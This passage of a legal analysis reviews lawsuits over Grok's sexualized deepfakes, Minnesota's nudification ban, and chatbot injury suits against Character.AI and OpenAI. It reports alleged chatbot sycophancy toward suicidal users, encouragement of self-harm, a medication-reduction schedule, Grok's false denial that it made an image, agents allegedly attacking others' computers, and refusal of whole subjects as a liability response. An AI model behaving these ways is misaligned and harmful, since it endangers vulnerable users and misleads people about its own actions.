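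The drawback of the deception claim is that much of it would disappear if xAI and the other companies told everyone plainly that Grok would sexualize photographs, and the pictures would continue. Baltimore would then depend on its argument that the practice is unfair whatever the companies disclose. An ordinance that protects consumers also fits a woman who uses X better than one who has no account and appears in a picture somebody else uploaded. A nuisance order, by contrast, could apply to the pictures themselves.

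The amount at stake will depend on what counts as one violation. In New Mexico, counting misled teenagers instead of misleading statements raised Meta's penalty to $375 million. Baltimore might count users, posts or pictures, and those numbers could differ greatly.

### Private wrongs and a public right

The January complaint asserts that the public has "a right to be free of nonconsensual sexualized or revealing deepfakes." Rios derives this right from rights to peace, privacy, comfort, health and safety. Most of these come from the Restatement's list of interests that a nuisance can interfere with, and repeating the list does not show that the public holds this right in common. Rhode Island's judges would probably say that each woman has her own private right not to appear in such a picture, and that these rights do not become a public right even when a million women hold them.

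One better argument is that Grok put everyone who posts a photograph at risk, which is roughly the test that Kendrick proposes. Molly Kelly, whose husband's best friend made fake pornography of her, told Minnesota legislators that "any child on any playground can be turned into a target in seconds." But a similar argument about gun crime failed to persuade the Illinois Supreme Court.

Another argument is that the pictures were a public nuisance because Grok posted them as replies in public threads. Baltimore alleges that residents came across them simply by using X. California's nuisance statute covers indecent things as well as unhealthy ones, and courts have long treated public displays of obscene material as nuisances. This argument would cover the replies on X, including many that no woman has sued over, but not the Tennessee pictures, which one man made privately and traded in closed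 groups.

The most persuasive evidence may be the burden on institutions that everyone relies on. xAI has told a court that it made more than 70,000 reports in 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearinghouse that passes such reports to the police. Each one may require an investigator to find out whether the child is real and in danger. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid gave weight to similar evidence about the warrants that Meta's unreviewed reports forced investigators to get. The January complaint does not make this argument, which an attorney general or a school district could make better than four individuals can.

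Special injury is easier to show. The person depicted in an image suffers a different kind of harm from people who see it in a feed or worry about being next. The plaintiffs resemble the driver who hits an obstruction that endangers everyone on the road. But the comparison works only if a judge accepts that the danger to everyone is itself a public injury. If only the people depicted were harmed, they have no public nuisance claim, though their private claims are strong.

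The nuisance count also adds little to what these plaintiffs can already win. Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, alleges that Grok made images that removed her hijab and put her in lingerie. She did not plead nuisance, but she still asks the court to order xAI to refuse requests to undress identifiable people, remove reported pictures within 72 hours and certify that it has complied. Nuisance would help her mainly if she wanted a fund to find and take down pictures of other women.

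### Grok's records as evidence

Causation, which took up much of the lead and opioid trials, should be simple to prove for the pictures on X, because the thread shows the original photograph, the user's instruction, the time and Grok's reply. When the South Carolina woman asked Grok about the picture of her, it answered that it had not made the picture and could not edit images at all. A chatbot's account of its own actions is poor evidence, and the company's server logs should show whether Grok made the picture.

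Logs are less decisive when a picture was made through another company's app. The Tennessee plaintiffs have to show which app the man used, that the app sent his requests to xAI and that Grok returned these pictures. The police have his phone and xAI should have its records, so the proof probably exists, but the complaint currently relies on what investigators told the families. Martin and colleagues also allege that xAI illegally possessed the pictures on its servers, which would make the stored copies part of the offense as well as evidence of it.

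A plaintiff who proves that Grok made a picture must still prove the harm that followed. The South Carolina woman can document five hours of lost work and a picture that just over a hundred people saw. Her lawyers will have more trouble putting a value on her fear that someone saved it. A jury might also assign part of the blame to the user who asked for the picture, whom xAI can identify from the same logs.

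The plaintiffs argue that xAI's conduct was unreasonable because its competitors had avoided the problem. They allege that xAI skipped or misused the usual filters on training data, requests and finished pictures, and never had outsiders properly test its safeguards before release. xAI had published some of Grok's standing instructions. One stated that, unless told otherwise, Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content," and another stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage.

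### xAI's defense

xAI's fullest account of its position comes from a different case, its suit to strike down a Minnesota law against undressing tools. There it describes Grok Imagine, its image generator, as a tool and the output as pictures "that users create." It says its rules forbid users to undress real people and that it enforces them. In 2026, by its own figures, it suspended 50,000 accounts, and its reports to the national clearinghouse led to 244 arrests. It has also begun suing users who get around its filters.

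These figures support xAI's claim that it takes the problem seriously. They also show that it can find offenders, so a judge may ask why so many got through before it did. An opioid distributor that reported 16 of 775 oversized orders faced a similar question. A declaration that xAI filed in Minnesota could also hurt it in the product cases. It describes image editing as a feature that the company can turn off selectively, which could be strong evidence for plaintiffs who must show that a safer design was feasible.

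The plaintiffs dispute that users create the pictures. Bot Mutiny quotes Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint: "A user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself." Martin and colleagues add that an image model typically starts from visual noise and refines it step by step, and that the user controls none of these steps after typing the request. The photographs sent to xAI's servers were lawful until Grok altered them. That is close to the definition of a material contribution, and a company that makes one loses its Section 230 protection.

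Minnesota's lawyers have made an argument that supports xAI's position on this question. To defeat its free speech claim, they argued that the company expresses nothing and that Grok Imagine only helps users generate content. If a court adopted that description, xAI could quote it in San José to argue that the pictures are other people's content. But the more xAI claims the pictures as its own speech, the harder it becomes to argue that someone else provided them.

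### Which images the First Amendment protects

A court can ban or punish an image far more easily if it belongs to a category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. Child pornography is one such category. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that states may ban it even when it is not obscene, mainly because making it requires the abuse of a child. Obscenity is another, and under *Miller v. California* (1973) it covers material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value.

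In 2002 the Court limited the first category in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. A 1996 federal law had banned sexual images that only appeared to show minors, including images made entirely by computer. The Court struck down that provision because such images record no crime and making them creates no victims. The government argued that the images might encourage abusers, but the Court found that link too indirect. But the plaintiffs had not challenged a separate clause on altered photographs of identifiable children, and the Court remarked that such pictures affect real children's interests. Congress responded in 2003 by narrowing the ban on computer-made images to those "indistinguishable" from images of real minors.

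The Tennessee pictures fall under the clause about identifiable children. Several federal appeals courts have held that such pictures have no First Amendment protection. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, has not held that, but in 2014 it upheld a conviction because the law passed the strictest constitutional test. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $300,000 to two children against a lawyer who had edited their faces into pornography to make a point as an expert witness. The lawyers for the Tennessee girls cite that case and rely on the same damages law.

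The law is much less clear for the rest of Grok's output. The Constitution protects a sexual picture of a child who does not exist unless it is obscene or, perhaps, indistinguishable from a photograph. Most of the 23,000 images probably showed real children, since the feature on X edited people's existing photographs. But federal child pornography law requires "sexually explicit conduct," which includes a lascivious display of the genitals but usually would not include a child in a bikini. The images are disturbing, but the 23,000 figure is not a count of federal crimes.

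Nude pictures of real adults made without their consent are not an established category of speech unprotected by the First Amendment. Minnesota argues in its brief that they are unprotected, citing *State v. Casillas* (2020). But in that case the state's high court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images because the law passed the strictest constitutional test, not because such images have no protection. A realistic fake may also be defamatory or invade privacy. The hardest case is a picture of an adult in a bikini, which is what the South Carolina woman who began the class action is complaining about. California's deepfake law may not help her, because it defines sexually explicit material by nudity or sexual conduct.

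An order that xAI stop making explicit pictures of real children is therefore unlikely to be reversed on appeal. The Tennessee plaintiffs go further and argue that a model able to make sexual pictures of adults cannot reliably avoid making them of children, so the only safe design makes no sexual pictures at all. That may overstate the technical problem, because a company can also check finished pictures for apparent age, though such checks make mistakes. An order requiring the plaintiffs' design would ban a great deal of lawful fiction and art.

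### Minnesota's ban on undressing tools

Minnesota passed a statute instead of suing. The law, which Reuters called the first of its kind in the country, bars websites, software developers and others from letting people use AI tools to produce a realistic picture showing an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original photograph did not show. Civil penalties run up to $500,000 per violation (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*), and victims can also sue for damages (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*). The law exempts tools that require real technical skill from the user, such as ordinary photo editing software, and leaves Section 230 intact. Only one legislator voted against it.

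A prosecutor enforcing this law does not have to identify a public right or show that a company was careless. The law applies even to a company that forbids users to undress people in images and enforces that rule, which is one of xAI's main objections. xAI told the court that a service whose users made 100,000 banned pictures could owe "an eye-popping $50 billion," according to The Next Web (2026). That figure is the maximum, and no court has imposed any penalty.

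xAI also argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and that it covers shirtless politicians, swimsuits and pictures of people who consented. The state replies that it regulates what a tool does, not what anyone expresses. It says a satirist can still use Photoshop, and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The answer about consent is weak, since legislators could have exempted people who agree to the picture and still protected everyone else. On swimsuits the state accepts the point. Its brief says the law covers a fully clothed person whom Grok has put in a Speedo. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the buttocks, so the law would reach many of the bikini pictures that made up the trend on X. That makes it more useful against Grok and harder to defend.

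The state's strongest argument is procedural. Because xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, the company must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. xAI offered a few examples of lawful pictures, while its own filing described tens of thousands of reports of suspected child abuse material.

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. In Frank (2026), *Order*, Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency block because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On September 4 he refused a longer one, again citing the delay, and found that the public interest favored the state. He left the First Amendment question for later. The federal Justice Department had supported xAI, and two civil liberties groups thought that some of the law's language went too far. Frank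 then refused to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

xAI won on October 2. The Eighth Circuit suspended the law while the company appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is a poor guide to how the judges will rule. xAI's suit names only the attorney general, and it is not clear that the order would stop a victim from suing under the law in the meantime.

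### Control over hosted, licensed and downloadable models

Rhode Island required a defendant to have control, at the time of the damage, over the thing that caused the nuisance. Whether the maker of an image model has that control depends on how it distributes the model.

| | Grok on X | The Tennessee app | Undressing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | xAI | Allegedly xAI, for the app | The site's operator |
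| Who can see a request | xAI | The app and, allegedly, xAI | The operator |
| Who can block it | xAI | Either company | The operator |
| Who can delete the result | X, for copies on X | The services where people trade it | The operator, for its own copies |

On X, the same corporate group ran the model, posted the picture and hosted it, and its control ended only when someone saved the picture and posted it elsewhere. No defendant in the paint, opioid or gun cases controlled so much of the process. The group could also have removed Grok's own replies without waiting for anyone to report them, and the January complaint treats the failure to build that ability as a separate defect.

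xAI's control over the Tennessee pictures depends on an inference. Martin and colleagues reason that a company with a valuable secret model will not hand out copies, so every app that uses Grok must send its requests to xAI's servers. They point to a service for business customers, Grok Imagine API, that xAI announced on January 28, 2026. By then the police had already arrested the man, so the girls' lawyers still have to show how his app got access before the announcement. If the requests did go through xAI, the company could have refused them, whatever its contract with the app. It may have known less about the person asking, because the app kept his account.

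xAI could argue that it was only a supplier, like an opioid distributor that never met the patient. But a distributor ships sealed bottles, and xAI's computers would have drawn each picture to order. SpaceX has warned investors that it may lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. xAI can cite the warning to support a defense based on control, and plaintiffs can cite it as proof that the risk was foreseeable.

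The maker of a downloadable model has no such control. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that undress people in photographs and had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of that year. According to the city, the sites relied on open-weight image models that people had retrained to make pornography. Chiu did not sue the companies that had released the original models. He used California's unfair competition law, which lets a public prosecutor base a claim on violations of other laws, including the state's bans on deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. Like Baltimore, San Francisco did not have to prove a public right.

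By mid-2025 one operator had settled and accepted a ban on running such sites, and ten of the 16 sites were offline or no longer available in California. Other operators were harder to reach because they were abroad or had hidden their names. An operator who loses a site can also download the same model and open another.

Suing the original model's maker would be difficult under either lead paint ruling. The maker gave up control when it published the weights, and a company that released a general image generator probably did not promote it for undressing people. The maker can best prevent the harm before release, by removing sexual images from the training data. A negligence claim over its failure to do so would fit the facts better than a nuisance claim, though the maker could answer that someone else retrained the model.

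Minnesota's law also applies to anyone who offers an undressing tool for download, which could include a site that distributes a model retrained for the purpose. A general model that takes skill to install and adapt might qualify for the exemption. Using Grok took no skill and was free at first, and the pictures became much rarer once xAI required a subscription. An order against one popular service could therefore reduce the harm considerably, even if people can still download similar models.

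## Injury suits over chatbot conversations

In October 2024 Megan Garcia brought the first wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company, in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after growing attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the app's design had contributed to his death.

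### The Garcia ruling

Garcia sued Character Technologies, the startup that ran the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had supplied technology. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Tech Policy Press. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss them all, arguing that the First Amendment bars suits over harmful speech, whether it comes from a song or a chatbot, and that product liability law does not cover services or intangible ideas.

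On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She agreed that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and cited a 2002 ruling that the video game *Mortal Kombat* was not one. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when the plaintiff complained about a defect in the app itself. Conway thought Garcia's case resembled the Lyft case, because the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects." She therefore treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it.

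Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech." The Free Speech Center reported that she limited this position to the current stage of the case and let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' output.

Rinkerman (2026) explains in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that Conway also kept Google in the case. The maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and the chips the app needed to run. She also accused Google of aiding and abetting, citing warnings from its employees in 2021 that people might read too much into such a model's words. Goldman pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*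 that the judge could not consider at this stage what Google later did about the warnings.

The component theory matters to any company whose model runs inside someone else's app, including xAI in the Tennessee case. The app's maker may be unable to pay, and Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she established no facts. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal early. FIRE, a free speech group, had supported an appeal and warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings on a new medium can become accepted "defaults" for decades. No appeals court will review this ruling, because the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. The ruling does not bind any other judge, though Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*,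 a statement from Garcia's side, called it "a tidal shift."

### The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. On November 6, the two organizations that had brought Garcia's case, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Four are about deaths, and in the other three, adults say ChatGPT led them into delusions.

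All eight suits concern the same model version, GPT-4o, and harm that arose in or after April 2025. In the petition that led to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to make users psychologically dependent. They object to its memory for intimate details, its humanlike show of empathy, its constant availability, its tendency to prolong conversations, and its sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user). They also say OpenAI released the product without reasonable safety testing and did not warn users or parents.

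Plaintiffs in four of the suits also allege that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Breaking a safety statute can count as negligence without further proof of carelessness, but the word "deliberately" will be hard to apply to a company whose employees never saw the conversation.

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued over a Connecticut woman's killing by her son. They had reason to object, because Murphy's order froze all the cases until a new judge took over. By August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers and warned them to work together, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability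 cases* (2026).

Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, and the group expects them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They had already filed a dozen in California's state courts. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day. One of the new private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

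| Suit | Court | Alleged harm | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | San Francisco | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Coordinated |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | San Francisco and Los Angeles | Four deaths, three cases of delusion | Coordinated |
| First County Bank | San Francisco | A woman killed by her son | Coordinated |
| The son's estate | Federal, Northern California | His killing of his mother and himself | Judge refused to pause or dismiss it, April 2026 |
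| Joshi | Federal, Florida | A man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Four suits of October 2026 | San Francisco | A 15-year-old's death; mental health harms | Expected to join the coordinated cases |

As of early December 2026, news reports showed no trial date in any of these cases and no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

In the main ruling so far, which was procedural, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to halt the federal suit by the son's estate while the state cases went ahead. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, and these may differ between self-harm and violence against others. The distinction could also matter in the coordinated proceeding, because a document showing that OpenAI knew some users were suicidal would help the bank's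 case less than the Raines'.

A private plaintiff can sometimes get a court order as well as damages. On the day of Seeborg's ruling, a San Francisco judge told OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). That order covered only one user, whereas a government suing for public nuisance could ask a judge to require changes to the product for everyone.

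### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on November 25, 2025. It said that Adam's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said he had described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted.

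The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that ChatGPT responded to the danger. But they also suggest that the software detected it more than 100 times, and a jury may ask why ChatGPT continued the conversations or why nobody at OpenAI reviewed the account.

TechSpot reported that OpenAI also blamed misuse, because its terms forbid users from asking for advice about suicide and tell them not to rely on output as a "sole source of truth." This defense looks weak because California's standard jury instruction lets misuse defeat a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that bans a particular request has foreseen it. A jury could still assign part of the fault to the user, which in California would reduce the award but not eliminate it. In New Jersey, Rose Cipollone's 80 percent share of the blame defeated her family's claim against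 a cigarette maker.

### Why "product" matters so much

In a negligence case, the Raines would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI could respond with evidence of its testing, the expert advice it received and what other companies were doing at the time. Strict liability for a defective design depends on the product, so a careful company can still lose. California goes further than most states by requiring the company to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. That would be hard for OpenAI, which would have to explain why its chatbot flattered a suicidal teenager. But strict liability applies only to products, and so OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service," according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

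*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. In 2023 a California trial judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook, reasoning that a platform that connects people is more like a service than a product. Later that year, the federal judge in the social media litigation declined to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each challenged feature was a product. Conway's approach in Garcia was closer to this feature-by-feature analysis. In Florida, the widow suing over the university shooting has argued that OpenAI itself describes ChatGPT as a product.

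Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it is easy to apply to an age check, a parental alert or a limit on session length, because the company can add any of these without deciding what the chatbot may say. Sycophancy is harder to classify. Engineers can increase or reduce it through training, like any other design feature, but users experience it only as words, so a defendant would argue that a complaint about excessive agreement is a complaint about content. A tendency to please users across millions of conversations looks more like a design choice than an opinion, but no appeals court has decided the question.

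A plaintiff may also have to show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review raises a difficulty, quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. If no engineer wrote the harmful sentence, an expert cannot point to the line of code that should have been different. But plaintiffs don't need to explain a particular sentence if they can show that a version without the defect was available. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering, which suggests that the company could measure and reduce the problem. Many of the safeguards the plaintiffs want, such as ending a conversation or passing it to a person, would also work without changing the model.

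### When the user was already ill

A California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT deepened the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Under the substantial factor test and the eggshell plaintiff rule, he can win even if a healthier user would have been unharmed, but he still has to separate the harm ChatGPT caused from the harm his disorder would have caused anyway.

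Chat logs give a plaintiff evidence that smokers who sued tobacco companies never had, because no record showed what a smoker was thinking with each cigarette. Social media companies can show which posts a teenager saw and for how long, but usually not how the teenager reacted. A chat log records both sides of the conversation and the time of each message. An expert can see when a delusion first appeared in the conversation, whether the user or the chatbot introduced it, and whether the chatbot challenged it. The log also includes any mention the user made of missing sleep or stopping medication, and the chatbot's reply.

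Experts can't tell from a chat log what would have happened without the chatbot. If OpenAI has kept the old model, they could feed the same messages to a safer version and compare the answers, but they would have to guess how the user would have responded to the safer answers. The log also leaves out the rest of the user's life. The user may have been exaggerating, writing fiction, or telling a friend something quite different the same evening.

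Both sides can also quote selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the Raines' complaint used excerpts that needed more context, and it filed the full transcripts under seal. In December the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. A jury will need to see long stretches of these conversations, because the preceding hundred messages can change how an alarming or reassuring reply looks.

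Logs are even less useful for showing general causation, that is, whether chatbots can cause psychosis or suicide at all. The petition cites recent psychiatric papers on how chatbots may reinforce delusions, but studying a group of users who became ill cannot establish how many would have become ill anyway. Plaintiffs can partly avoid this problem by claiming that ChatGPT made an existing illness worse or gave a specific piece of dangerous advice. The epilepsy case is simpler because nobody disputes that stopping anti-seizure medication can kill. The parties will probably argue over whether the woman followed ChatGPT's schedule and whether the schedule was unsafe.

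For causation on her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed. A parent can act on a warning, but one shown to an adult who already believes that the chatbot has revealed a conspiracy may have no effect. Lawyers for such users are therefore better off arguing that OpenAI should have interrupted the conversation.

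### Books, songs and advice from strangers

In 1988 two people ate mushrooms that a guide had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The Ninth Circuit held in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* that the physical book was a product but its ideas were not, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an essay by a writer at FIRE, traces the same reasoning through other disputes. Courts rejected a mother's suit against the maker of Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide, a suit over video games blamed for the Columbine school shooting, and *McCollum v. CBS*, which blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for a suicide.

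These cases raise First Amendment issues even though private people brought them, because the Supreme Court held in 1964 that a court awarding damages for speech is exercising state power. *McCollum* matters most in San Francisco, because it is a California appellate decision and the coordinated cases are in a California trial court.

Character Technologies relied on these cases to argue that the medium made no difference. Conway replied that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech," Courthouse News reported. She wanted the company to explain how chatbot output resembled books or games. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory, and it did leave a good deal out. People plainly use chatbots to get information and ideas, and even on her own view they have a right to receive both.

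A more useful test may be whether the claim depends on the content of the words. A family sued Netflix over *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide, and tried to avoid the older cases by blaming the recommendation algorithm. The judge rejected the claim because "without the content, there would be no claim." If courts applied that test strictly, it would defeat most of the suits against OpenAI, whatever features the complaints describe.

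But the publishers and musicians in the older cases addressed the general public. The songwriter in *McCollum* knew nothing about the listener, and California courts require a very high degree of foreseeability before holding anyone liable for a suicide. ChatGPT allegedly replied to one person who had just described wanting to die. The epilepsy case is closest to the mushroom guide case because both involve bad information, but the chatbot allegedly asked about the user's prescription and drew up a schedule. A doctor who did that would owe the patient a duty of care.

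Tone also compares a chatbot with a stranger. In a 1959 Pennsylvania case, a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The court found no liability, reasoning that an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can decide for himself. This reasoning fits the ChatGPT plaintiffs poorly, because several were minors or, by their own account, delusional. Tone accepts that the analogies weaken when a speaker knowingly helps, for example by coaching someone through a bank robbery after hearing the plan.

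The widow in the Florida case, Vandana Joshi, alleges that kind of collaboration. OpenAI says it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the theory that Congress preserved against gun sellers. She argues OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account. The claim will probably depend on whether anything in his conversations alerted the company, or should have.

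Tone's best point is that an AI company facing strict liability might make its chatbot refuse whole subjects, because it can't check every answer in advance the way a newspaper can read every sentence before printing it. A teenager worried about a friend might then get no answer about the warning signs of suicide, and a patient might get none about side effects. Negligence carries less of this risk, because a company that took reasonable precautions is not liable for every bad answer. Courts could also limit strict liability to features such as age checks and alerts. Either approach would let chatbots keep giving ordinary information, though a cautious company may still refuse more than the law requires.

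### One judge and separate trials

The first eight plaintiffs or their relatives ranged from 16 to 48 years old, and some died while others survived. They differ too much for a class action, as injury plaintiffs usually do. But the parent who sued OpenAI on October 13 over its collection of children's data proposed a class, and in that case the company allegedly did much the same thing to every child.

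Coordination requires less similarity. Under California's statute, courts consider whether the cases share a significant question of fact or law, whether one judge would handle them more efficiently, and whether they would be likely to settle without coordination. In 1992 a California appeals court ordered coordination of some 600 breast implant suits, although the implants, manufacturers and injuries all varied. The ChatGPT plaintiffs are suing the same defendants over the same version of one product. Their lawyers expected to question at least 20 company witnesses. If each of the original eight plaintiffs had done so separately, there would have been at least 160 depositions.

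The suits share questions about what OpenAI knew, how it tested GPT-4o and whether ChatGPT is a product. One judge can decide the legal questions once and let the plaintiffs share the evidence. Each family would still need its own trial on causation and damages, though bellwether trials of a few cases could help the parties settle the rest.

Suppose juries hear four cases, reject two and award $12 million and $4 million in the others, an average of $4 million across all four. A family whose chat log closely resembles the one in the $12 million case will ask for more than the average. A plaintiff with a long illness and an ambiguous log will get less. Most plaintiffs will accept a discount to avoid the risk of losing or years of appeals. Four trials are a small sample, and if the plaintiffs' lawyers chose all four, the average would overstate what the remaining cases are worth.

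A few large verdicts would bring many more suits, while a few defense verdicts would discourage lawyers who are paid only if they win. The plaintiffs' lawyers said in their petition that they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants, and ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. OpenAI can prevent either kind of verdict by confidentially settling the strongest cases before trial. Garcia's case ended in a confidential settlement, so other families did not learn what a jury would award.

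The people shown undressed in pictures made with Grok have a more direct claim, because the picture is itself the injury. They don't have to prove that software can cause depression or that a reader believed what it wrote, and they did not agree to any terms of use covering the picture. Their own fault is rarely an issue. Courts also have settled reasons to deny First Amendment protection to sexual pictures of real children, but no comparable rule for chatbot messages that encourage despair. A death may bring a far larger award than a picture, but federal law fixes the amount each of the Tennessee girls can claim, so they have a much better chance of suing as a class and don't need a bellwether trial to establish a claim's value.

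## Florida's and California's nuisance claims against OpenAI

The families suing OpenAI want compensation for their own losses, while Florida and California have asked courts to treat the company's conduct as a public nuisance. Florida sued on June 1, 2026, over what ChatGPT tells its users. California sued on November 16 over OpenAI's testing of experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), which allegedly attacked other organizations' computers. By early December, neither state had a reported ruling on its nuisance claim.

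### Florida's tenth count

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier was the first state official to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County, names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants and brings ten counts. Four rely on the state's consumer protection law, and five allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The tenth alleges public nuisance under sections 60.05 and 823.01 of the Florida Statutes and the common law.

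Uthmeier defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health." A judge is unlikely to apply this definition literally, since many lawful businesses annoy their communities. He also pleads the narrower elements that other courts require, alleging that OpenAI acted unreasonably and injured public rights to health, safety and peace.

The harms he lists are self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dependence on AI and cognitive decline. The evidence for them is uneven. He cites tests in which researchers posed as teenagers and got dangerous advice from ChatGPT, but these don't measure how many people it has hurt. A Drexel University study found signs of addiction in teenagers' online posts, which can't show how common the problem is. In a four-week MIT study, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may also lead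 people to use it more. To win treatment money for a whole population, Florida would need something like the statewide estimate that New Mexico presented against Meta.

Two teenagers whose deaths the complaint describes lived outside Florida, Adam Raine in California and the other in Texas, so their deaths are evidence of the danger but not injuries to Florida's public. The complaint also describes killings in Florida, at Florida State University in 2025 and of two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026. Those were crimes by people who had allegedly consulted ChatGPT, so Florida must persuade a judge that the users' own acts did not break the chain of causation.

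### How much the nuisance count borrows

The nuisance count is eleven paragraphs long and describes no separate misconduct. Uthmeier identifies the wrongful conduct as "specifically that described in Counts I-IX." He argues that it was unreasonable because OpenAI offered ChatGPT without reasonable care and failed to warn of risks it knew about, which repeats the negligence and warning claims.

If the other nine counts fail, whether the nuisance count survives will depend on why they failed. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product would end the two strict liability counts but not the nuisance count, which doesn't require a product. A finding that OpenAI took reasonable care and misled nobody would leave Florida with little conduct to call unreasonable. Chicago's suit against the gun makers failed partly for that reason. The nuisance claim would also fail if ChatGPT had not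 caused the harms, or if Section 230 or the First Amendment protected its answers, because those two defenses apply whatever the plaintiff calls the claim.

Winning on another count would considerably strengthen Florida's nuisance claim. Judge Biedscheid relied partly on the consumer protection verdict when he found Meta's conduct unreasonable, and Florida could make the same argument if it proved that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. Florida would still have to connect the misleading statements to a harm that the public shares.

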